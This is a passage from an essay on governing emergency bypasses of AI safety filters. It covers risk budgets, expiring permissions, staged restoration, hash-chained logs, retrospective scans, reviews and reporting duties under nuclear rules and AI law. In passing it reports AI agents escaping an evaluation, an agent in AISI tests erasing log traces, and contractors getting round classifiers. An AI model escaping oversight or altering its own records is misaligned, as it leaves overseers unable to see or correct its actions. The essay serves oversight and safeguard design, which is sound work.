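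Added probability is also useful after the event. NRC inspection guidance uses it to judge how serious a lapse was, because an annual rate alone doesn't reflect how long the plant was in that condition. A small risk left uncorrected for months can matter more than a large one that lasted an hour.

### The same calculation for an AI filter

An AI service's risk budget is the most additional expected harm a bypass may cause before it must end. The busiest of the hypothetical services handles a million requests an hour and gives 9.5 extra harmful answers an hour while its filter is off.

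On the earthquake line, bypassing the filter during a two-hour repair would prevent two deaths, and one harmful answer in 100 causes a death. If the company wants the benefit to be at least ten times the harm, it can accept up to 0.2 expected deaths, or 20 harmful answers. A budget of 19 is just within that limit and, at 9.5 harmful answers an hour, allows the filter to stay off for 19 ÷ 9.5 = 2 hours.

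| What the operator switches off | Extra harmful answers an hour | Time with a budget of 19 | Time with a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter, for 2% of traffic | 0.19 | 100 hours | 32 minutes |
| The filter, for everyone | 9.5 | 2 hours | 38 seconds |
| The filter, for everyone, and attackers notice | 99.5 | 11 minutes | 4 seconds |

The filter can stay off much longer if it is off for only a small share of traffic. A budget that allows two hours with no filter for anyone would allow about four days if only 2% of traffic were exempt, assuming exempt users send harmful requests at the average rate. Vetted hospitals should have a lower rate, though one stolen account could push the group's rate far above average.

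In the bottom row, word has spread that the filter is off, and harmful attempts have risen from 10 to 100 an hour. The model answers all 100. With the filter on and no extra attackers, it would have answered only 0.5 an hour, so the bypass adds 99.5 harmful answers an hour.

A budget of 0.1 means the operator accepts roughly a one-in-ten chance of a single harmful answer. This might suit a filter that guards against something much worse than scams. The budget allows the filter to be off for everyone for only 38 seconds, which is too short to help anyone, so in practice the operator would never switch it off for everyone. The exemption could last 32 minutes, which is also short.

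The limit also has to change if conditions change. Suppose the operator sets a two-hour timer and attackers find out after one hour that the filter is off. The first hour adds 9.5 harmful answers and the second adds 99.5, for a total of 109, almost six times the budget of 19. To stay within budget, the operator would have to restore the filter less than six minutes after the attackers arrived. It can do that only if someone is watching for a rise in misuse and can act immediately.

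### When a shorter time doesn't help much

Dividing by an hourly rate assumes that harm builds up steadily. The operator should first subtract the immediate harm from attackers who have saved up questions:

time allowed = (risk budget − immediate harm) ÷ added harm per hour

If the operator expects prepared attackers to get five harmful answers almost at once, the remaining budget is 14 and the limit falls from two hours to about an hour and a half. If it expects them to get 19 or more, no bypass is short enough to be safe, and the operator needs a narrower measure.

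Anthropic assumes that weapons misuse takes weeks. If so, the hourly rate of harm is small and the formula allows the filter to stay off for a long time. But one prepared attacker could still do enough immediate harm to use up the whole budget.

Repeated bypasses also need a combined limit, because ten bypasses that each stay within 19 harmful answers could add up to 190. The operator could set a yearly limit of, say, 57 harmful answers, which would allow three full two-hour bypasses or many shorter ones. Once that limit is reached, any further bypass would need approval from an executive, who should first ask why the filter keeps failing.

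### Why nobody knows the real rates

The invented service's rate of 10 harmful requests an hour is only an example. A real operator has to estimate its own rate, mostly from what its filter catches, and those counts leave out the harmful requests the filter misses. If the filter is faulty, its recent counts may also be wrong.

Harmful requests are so rare that reading a sample of conversations can't reliably measure their rate. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and found nothing harmful, that result would still be statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, which on this service would be 3,000 harmful requests an hour instead of 10.

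Past data also come from periods when the filter was on. Some people don't send harmful requests because they expect a block, and they might start if they heard the filter was off. The operator has little way to measure this in advance, since a proper test would mean switching off the filter and telling people.

The damage from harmful answers also varies enormously. Most may lead to nothing, while one exploit might shut down a hospital. An average based on a year without such a severe case would understate the expected damage, and the operator will rarely find out what anyone did with an answer.

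The core damage figures of a nuclear plant are uncertain too, but they come from detailed models of pumps, valves and pipes, which don't have to account for attackers who may try harder when they learn that a filter is off. The formula is therefore less reliable for AI, and the operator shouldn't treat "2 hours" as a precise answer. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 95 extra harmful answers an hour, the same budget allows anything from 19 hours to 12 minutes.

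### Setting a limit anyway

With a range that wide, the operator can choose which end to use based on which mistake would be worse. On the earthquake line, restoring a faulty filter too early leads to about one death an hour, and it would take about a tenfold rise in misuse to cancel out the benefit of the bypass. A middle estimate and a two-hour limit seem reasonable there. For a filter that blocks working exploits, the operator should use the high estimate because the harm is permanent.

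The operator should use the shortest time limit that applies, which may not be the one set by the risk budget. If the budget allows two hours but engineers can have the previous classifier running in 40 minutes, the bypass should last 40 minutes. If the only reviewer can concentrate for an hour, the limit is an hour unless someone takes over.

It can do most of this work before any incident and put the results in a short list, like an airline's. For the services in this example, the list might look like this:

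| Bypass | Longest time before renewal | If the fault remains when the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence filter off for the emergency line | 2 hours | Renew with a new approver, or send callers to human call-takers |
| Cyber filter off for one verified company under attack | 24 hours | Check the account again before renewing |
| Cyber filter off for the public | Not allowed | Use the fallback model |
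| Weapons filter off for the public | Not allowed | Take the model offline |

These time limits are judgements, and another company might reasonably choose different ones. Their advantage is that someone chose them calmly before the incident, when they could consult the misuse team, rather than under pressure from customers. During the incident, staff could use the formula to shorten a limit but would have to go through the renewal process to lengthen one, because a tired team that wants more time can easily put an optimistic estimate into the formula.

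### Automatic expiry

People forget to switch things back on. The engineer who turned off the filter may go to bed, or the team may move on to the next problem once the complaints stop. With automatic expiry, a timer ends the bypass unless someone with authority renews it, so the filter comes back on even if everyone forgets.

It is safer to turn the filter off with a permission that expires than to rely on a scheduled job to turn it back on. The operator issues a permission that contains its own end time, and the software checks for a valid permission each time it handles a request. If it can't find one, or the permission has expired, it uses the filter, so a crash ends the bypass early instead of extending it. With a scheduled job, the operator switches the filter off and sets the job to switch it on again in, say, two hours. If the job crashes, or the server that runs it goes down in the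 same outage, the filter stays off indefinitely.

Expiry should also apply to tasks already under way. Otherwise, an AI agent that started a three-day task during a two-hour bypass could keep working without the filter long after it was restored for everyone else. The software can prevent this by checking before every action that the bypass permission is still valid.

ClawNex is a security product for companies that run AI agents. Its *Break-Glass* documentation describes an emergency mode in which all traffic to the AI models bypasses the product's filter. The mode is meant for times when LiteLLM, the gateway the product relies on, is down. An administrator gives a reason, chooses a duration between 15 minutes and four hours, and types "CONFIRM". Every screen then shows a red banner with a countdown, and the system raises a critical alert. The filter returns when the timer runs out or someone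 ends the bypass early.

After each bypass, the administrator has to wait 15 minutes before starting another. According to ClawNex, this cool-down prevents rapid switching on and off. It does much less to limit the total time the filter is off. An administrator who starts a new four-hour bypass after every cool-down would keep the filter off for 240 of every 255 minutes, or 94% of the time.

A longer cool-down would reduce that figure, but it would also force a faulty filter back on during a real emergency. A cap on total hours off, such as six in any week without an executive's approval, would limit repeated use more directly. The cool-down could then stay short and serve the purpose ClawNex describes.

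The other controls are also weak. The documented steps don't include a second approver, and the stated reason needs to be only ten characters long. ClawNex's acceptable uses include a client demonstration that can't be interrupted by downtime, which would fall far short of the test of serious harm to users or outsiders. The product shows that a countdown, a visible warning and automatic expiry are practical to build, but these features don't justify disabling the filter for a bad reason.

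### What should happen when the timer runs out?

If the filter is still faulty when it comes back on, it will cause the same harm again. On the earthquake line, it would again block people who describe injuries, perhaps while the commander was on another call. The system should therefore warn the commander and the safety owner well before the filter comes back on, for example 30 minutes ahead and again at ten.

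By the time the bypass ends, the operator should know what will replace it. The operator can restore the repaired filter, use a previous version, send users elsewhere or close the service. The commander should choose one of these as the default before approving the bypass, so that the service doesn't return to a filter known to be broken.

The response team may need to renew the bypass. The FAA's rules for aircraft are a good model, because an airline can grant itself one extension but must persuade someone outside the company to get another. For an AI filter, the renewal should come from a person who didn't approve the original bypass. The original approver has a reason to defend the earlier decision, and after several hours may be too tired to notice that the situation has changed.

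A new approver who asks only whether the filter is still broken will almost always renew the bypass, so they should go through the five conditions again as if nobody had approved it before. An exemption that wasn't ready two hours ago may be ready now, or extra call-takers may have started work. The renewal should be no longer than the original period, and the harm so far should count against the same risk budget. If the line has already used its budget of 19, whoever signs the renewal should know that they are accepting more harm than the company planned for.

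If handing over to a new approver takes 20 minutes and starts 10 minutes before the timer runs out, the filter will come back on before the new approver has decided whether to keep it off. That is acceptable for a shopping assistant, but for an emergency line, the new approver should join the incident at least 30 minutes before the timer runs out.

### Bringing the filter back in stages

A repaired filter may still have the original fault or a new one, so switching it on for everyone at once could restart the incident. Software teams often release a risky change to a small share of users first, and an operator can restore a filter the same way.

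The repaired classifier can start in annotate-only mode, where it flags requests without blocking them. On the hypothetical service, the bad update blocked 50,000 harmless requests an hour. If the repaired version would still block tens of thousands, the engineers can see that the repair failed before it affects any user. They should also test it on texts that it ought to block, because a classifier that blocks nothing would draw no complaints about wrongly blocked requests.

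Next, the operator turns on blocking in stages. The traffic that is still unfiltered during these stages uses up some of the risk budget. Suppose the filter covers 10% of traffic for 20 minutes, then half for another 20 minutes, then everything. Those 40 minutes add about 4.4 harmful answers. To stay within a budget of 19, the operator has to begin the first stage about 92 minutes after the switch-off, instead of waiting the full two hours.

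The operator can restore the filter first where misuse is most likely or where a filter mistake would harm users least, such as for new accounts sending requests in bulk. It could be restored last for people calling about injuries. If the filter fails again at any stage, the operator should go back to the fallback model or another prepared alternative, if there is one. Returning to a full bypass would need a new approval.

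The bypass should end once the repair succeeds, even if there is time left. People tend to treat a limit as time they are entitled to, especially when the remaining work is dull. The FAA allows up to 120 days for category D repairs, but tells airlines to make repairs at the earliest opportunity.

### The Southall rail crash

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed passenger train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people.

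British trains had an automatic warning system that sounded a horn in the cab when the train approached a caution or stop signal, and applied the brakes if the driver didn't respond. On this train the system was faulty, and staff had switched it off. The driver missed two caution signals before the red one, and no horn sounded for any of them. The train also carried a newer system that could have stopped it automatically, but that was switched off too.

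Letting a train finish its journey with a broken warning system can be sensible, because stopping it on the line creates other dangers. But the railway's rules set no firm point at which such a train had to leave service, so the company could keep running it at full speed with passengers on board and fit the repair around the timetable. A list like an airline's would have set a deadline and conditions, such as a lower speed or a second person in the cab to watch for signals.

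A working warning system might not have prevented the crash, since a driver could acknowledge the horn out of habit and carry on. But a driver used to the horn may rely on it without realising, and so be less attentive than one who never had it. Staff at an AI company could come to rely on a filter in the same way. Reviewers who have spent months looking only at what a classifier flags may be poor at finding harmful answers without it.

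### Normalisation of deviance

Each journey that ends safely with a broken warning system makes the next one seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this damage, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

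People in such a case can forget the original standard without knowingly breaking a rule, because they compare today's problem with last month's and find it only slightly worse.

Several bypasses in a row without harm are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each bypass has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 60% chance that ten in a row will cause none (0.95^10). A team with that record might conclude that the filter hardly matters. AI operators are especially likely to make this mistake because they would not see much of the harm and may not hear about it.

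Something similar may have happened during OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, though it isn't clear whether the agents' escape in May made the June alert seem less serious.

Automatic expiry doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because a team can let every bypass expire on time and start another the next day. The operator also needs to count bypasses. For example, after the third bypass of the same filter in three months, staff could need an executive's approval to use the emergency procedure for that fault again. The company would then have to repair the classifier, build the missing exemption or fallback, or decide through its normal policy process that the filter should block less.

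## What must be recorded, reported and investigated afterwards?

A company can count its filter bypasses only if it records them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons hadn't run on part of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the traffic came from platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off blocking there. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

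The same flag also switched off logging, so reviewers saw nothing that the classifiers might have detected. Anthropic didn't consider these platforms in the risk assessment it published in February 2026, while the gap was still open. An emergency bypass that nobody records could stay hidden in the same way, although this gap wasn't the result of one.

### What to write down

The record should let someone who wasn't there work out what changed, why, and for whom. Staff should write down their reasons before they switch the filter off, because knowing how a decision turned out can change how people explain it.

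Here is a specimen for an invented incident on the earthquake advice line, which receives a million requests an hour.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Since an update at 13:40, the violence filter has blocked about 50,000 harmless requests an hour, many of them descriptions of injuries. Two hospitals confirmed by phone that callers weren't getting advice |
| Alternatives rejected | Previous classifier: won't load, and the repair needs about 50 minutes. Fallback model: sits behind the same filter. Human call-takers: can't reach everyone |
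| Who asked | Operations lead, 13:58 |
| Who approved | Incident commander, 14:06. The safety owner reviewed the decision at 14:25 and agreed |
| Exact change | Violence filter moved from blocking to annotate-only, on the emergency line only. All other filters stay on |
| Start and end | Blocking stopped at 14:10. It returned for 10% of traffic at 15:00, for half at 15:20 and for everyone at 15:40. Automatic expiry: 16:10 |
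| Substitute protections | One reviewer reads the highest-scoring conversations. Tools off. Limit of 30 messages an hour per caller |
| Traffic that passed without blocking | About 1.3 million requests, kept with their answers |
| Expected extra harm | About 12 harmful answers, from a risk budget of 19 |
| Signs of misuse | Reviewer suspended two accounts at 14:47 |

The 1.3 million requests are made up of all traffic for the first 50 minutes, 90% of it for the next 20 and half of it for the last 20.

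Software should record the times and the exact change by copying the settings before and after, so that staff only have to type the reasons, the alternatives and the names. A tired engineer recording the change by hand may write down what they meant to change, which could be narrower than what they did change.

Teams under pressure will probably skip the row for rejected alternatives first, although it is very useful later. In the specimen, that row shows that the fallback model didn't help because it sat behind the same faulty filter, a problem engineers can fix before the next incident.

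*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), which proposes rules for AI agents that defend computer networks, suggests checking whether a record is complete by measuring the share of required evidence that is available when an incident happens. The default pass mark is 95%, so the specimen would fail if even one of its ten rows were empty. However, this measure counts every item equally, even though a missing end time is much worse than a missing note on who asked.

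### Keeping the log out of reach

The people and AI agents who use a bypass shouldn't be able to edit the record of it. A commander who misjudged the emergency has a motive to make the stated reasons look stronger, and an attacker who exploited the bypass would want to erase the traces. An agent might do the same, as one did in AISI's tests.

Kang and colleagues propose keeping the evidence in a store that the agent can't rewrite. For agents that can take high-impact actions, they recommend a one-way channel, which lets a system send entries to the store but not change them.

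A hash chain can reveal tampering with the log. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the next, and anyone who checks the chain will find the break. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the team, such as an auditor.

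A log like this preserves false reasons as well as true ones, and it is no use if nobody writes the entry. The switch that stops blocking should therefore leave logging on. Staff can test this by sending a harmless marked prompt at the start of the bypass and checking that it appears in the log.

### Scanning what got through

A retrospective scan runs the restored filter over everything that passed while it was off. The scan can identify people who misused the system during that period, and it gives the operator a better estimate of the harm than the one made during the incident.

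The operator first has to save the traffic from the bypass period. If the service deletes conversations on a schedule, staff should pause the deletion before the bypass begins. They need the requests, the answers, the account, the time, the model version and any actions an agent took. On an emergency line, this material includes people's injuries and addresses, so only the reviewers should have access, and the operator should set a date for deleting it.

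A scan that finds nothing harmful is weak evidence unless the repaired filter has already passed its tests on harmful texts. The scan can be more thorough than the live filter because nobody is waiting for an answer. The operator can use a slower, more accurate model and have it read everything from one account together, which helps catch someone who splits a harmful project into questions that each look innocent.

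People then review the requests that the scan flags. Suppose the earthquake line's restored filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. About 13 of the 1.3 million requests were harmful, so the scan flags about 12 of those and about 650 harmless ones. Reading every flagged request takes about 33 hours at three minutes each, so reviewers should start with the highest scores.

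Next, the operator can suspend the accounts, cancel their access keys, and look at what the same users did before and after the bypass. Some hits will be mistakes even after review, so users need a way to object. OpenAI, for example, tells customers to contact support if they believe it has wrongly limited their access to its cyber models and they can't wait for the seven-day restriction to end.

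Finally, the operator warns anyone in danger. If a user asked for help breaking into a named company, that company needs to know quickly. A caller who received dangerous medical advice needs a correction within minutes, so the scan on the emergency line should start while the filter is still off.

### What Anthropic's scan found

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message that a person had sent in its contractor traffic during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content, according to The Next Web.

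| Flagged transcripts | Number | What Anthropic's staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | The article doesn't mention a review |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

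The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons. Anthropic didn't read most of the contractors' red-teaming transcripts, though reading all 378 would have taken a few days. It found nothing in a random sample of 30, but there could still be a problem in as many as one in ten, or more than 30 of the 378.

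The scan also covered what people wrote but apparently not what the models answered, so it may have missed exchanges that look harmless when only the user's messages are read.

Anthropic wrote that, because of the episode, it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February assessment, raising the risk level from very low to low.

### What a scan can't do

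A scan can't recall an answer, so an exploit that someone obtained at 14:30 still works after the operator closes the account.

The restored filter also misses the same things it missed before. If a user disguised a request well enough to fool the classifier, the request would have got through with the filter on, and the scan will miss it too. A clean result therefore means only that the bypass let through little that the filter would have caught.

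Some customers may leave the provider nothing to scan, because companies that handle sensitive data can sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. For these customers, OpenAI can block individual suspicious cyber requests in the API as well as suspend access. That seems sensible, since a provider that keeps no text has to rely more on checks made at the time of the request.

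A provider that switches off a filter for everyone would also switch it off for customers whose traffic it can't review later. It should leave the filter on for those customers, or make the bypass conditional on their agreeing to temporary storage. If the contract allows, the provider could instead keep only the classifier's scores, which would show roughly how many harmful requests got through but not what anyone asked.

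### The review

Software companies often hold a blameless review after an incident. The reviewers assume that staff acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. People are more willing to describe their own errors if they don't expect punishment. This protection shouldn't cover someone who hid a bypass or used it for their own purposes.

The review should start by establishing why the filter failed, in more detail than "a bad update". On the earthquake line, the reviewers would ask why testing missed the fault, and might find that the test set contained threats and insults but no descriptions of injuries.

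Reviewers should then ask why no narrower measure was ready and whether the bypass helped. In the example, the faulty classifier's labels show which requests it would have blocked, including about 65,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could read a random sample of 300 of them. The sample would be too small to measure how many deaths the bypass prevented, but it would show whether the callers had serious injuries or mostly wanted advice about bruises. Records from the human call-takers would show whether they could have handled more of the urgent cases.

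Krebs on Security's article on the November 2025 Cloudflare outage includes useful questions from Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber. She asks which protections people turned off or bypassed and for how long, who approved the emergency changes, and whether staff moved work to personal devices or unapproved services. She also asks whether anyone set up new accounts or connections "just for now", whether there is a plan to undo all these changes, and what the deliberate fallback will be next time.

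Nearly all of these apply to an AI filter. The question about unapproved services is easy to overlook because the provider's own log won't show whether anyone used them. If a filter blocked a customer's staff for an hour before the bypass, some of them may have moved to an unfiltered model and stayed there.

A good review produces changes that don't depend on people being more careful. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This followed incidents in tests that outside organisations ran with reduced cyber safeguards. The company also extended its offline monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents, and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

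### Can the company investigate itself?

The company has the logs and the expertise, but it also decides which period and questions the review covers. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the week of the Hugging Face attack.

To review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude called the report largely faithful but found one section more reassuring than the evidence supported. It also objected to the full redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour.

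Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it released the report without addressing them in more detail, saying it hadn't had time. The reviewer was also Anthropic's own product, as Claude pointed out. An AI reviewer that can read thousands of messages in minutes could be very useful for finding gaps in a bypass record, but it isn't independent.

Outsiders can ask questions that a company left out. After Anthropic first replied to him about the incidents in its cyber evaluations, US Representative Greg Casar wrote again to ask whether anyone had seen anomalous activity in its test environments before 23 July. He said Anthropic hadn't answered this question the first time, and he cited a warning that OpenAI had missed in late May. Someone investigating a bypass should also ask whether anyone saw anomalous activity before the first alarm, because the first warning often comes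 much earlier.

Sometimes an outsider finds the problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without biology classifiers. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

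### What nuclear plants must report

A US nuclear plant that uses the emergency permission in 10 CFR 50.54(x) to depart from its technical specifications must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even if nothing goes wrong. It must do so as soon as practical and within one hour of the departure, under 10 CFR 50.72(b)(1). It then has 60 days under 10 CFR 50.73 to send a written report that covers the causes, the safety consequences, the corrective actions and any similar earlier events.

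The duty to report begins when the departure occurs, whether or not it causes harm. An outside expert can therefore question the decision while there is still time to change it, and the regulator can notice if several plants keep needing the same exception.

Pilots have a lighter duty than nuclear operators. Under 14 CFR 91.3(c), a pilot who breaks a flight rule in an emergency has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. This may be enough partly because air traffic controllers can usually see the deviation on radar. Nobody outside an AI company can see that a filter is off, so the nuclear rule is the better example to follow.

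### Would AI law require a report?

If a leading AI company switched off its public cyber filter for three hours, restored it and found no harm, the main AI laws probably wouldn't require it to report the bypass as an incident.

| Rules | Is it a reportable incident? | Who receives reports | Deadline for incidents that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably not | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
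| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Disabling a filter for three hours doesn't meet this definition if no such harm results.

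The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, might still require an updated report. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. The Code gives near misses as an example. If the explanation relied on a cyber filter always being on, a company that disabled the filter would probably have to update the report.

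California's SB 53 requires companies to "report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days", as Anthropic put it when endorsing the bill. Staff deliberately switching off a filter is not one of the four kinds of incident the law lists. The four are death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

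New York gives companies less time to report incidents but otherwise follows California's approach closely. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to report a critical failure of technical controls if it gave clear evidence of increased risk. A bypass might have counted if staff lost control of it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

These rules give companies a reason not to scan the unfiltered traffic, because their deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident or decides that one has happened. A company that never scans is less likely to have anything to report, while one that does may find a user who obtained an exploit and trace it to a victim, which starts the deadline. A duty that begins with the bypass itself, like the nuclear one, would remove that incentive.

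Copying the one-hour deadline exactly could cause problems. A public notice could attract attackers, and small companies bypass minor filters too often for any agency to read every report. If commanders expect an immediate call from a regulator, some will leave a harmful filter on. A confidential report within a day, only for filters against severe harms, would avoid most of these problems. Kang and colleagues propose reporting at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days for network defence agents. That schedule would suit the three-hour case, because the scan may take days and the review weeks.

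### Would the bypass break the company's own promises?

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A bypass that isn't a reportable incident could therefore still be illegal if the company promised in its framework to keep the filter on.

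Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to such a promise for chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Switching off the public's biology filter for three hours would seem to contradict that.

But the policy also lets Anthropic depart from the practices described in its risk reports if it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes, as opposed to temporary ones, don't significantly increase risk. A three-hour bypass would therefore probably comply with the policy if Anthropic disclosed it or decided that it wasn't noteworthy.

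Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each may leave out up to the last 30 days before publication. The public might therefore not hear about a bypass that happened just after one report's cut-off until about seven months later. The board could hear sooner, because staff can report possible violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any violation it confirms that involves a material safety risk.

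Anthropic could easily publish a list of its bypasses, since it has already disclosed much smaller lapses. Anthropic's (2026) list of changes to the policy includes an admission from 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late.

The scaling policy is voluntary, however. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic relies on a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers cyberattacks and the company's response to safety incidents. Whether a bypass violates the California law depends on that framework's wording.

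OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a highly capable model, but doesn't appear to set rules for suspending those safeguards afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a similar gap. It says the company aims to share information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That might cover a long bypass of a weapons filter, but probably not an uneventful three-hour one.

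*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looked for missing responsibilities in how companies govern their internal use of AI agents. It combined the published frameworks of all three companies, along with related documents and laws, into a description of one generic developer. It found nobody named as responsible for reporting incidents, or for pausing or restricting a model. It found someone with authority to temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The paper notes that the companies may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly.

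Vague promises are common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found major decisions qualified by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so they may have nobody inside the company checking either.

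A company could fix this for bypasses by publishing a short addition to its framework that lists the permitted bypasses, their time limits, who must approve each one, and when the company will tell a regulator. The framework would then allow bypasses within those limits and clearly prohibit longer or secret ones. The company could keep the exact triggers confidential so that attackers don't learn which emergency to fake.
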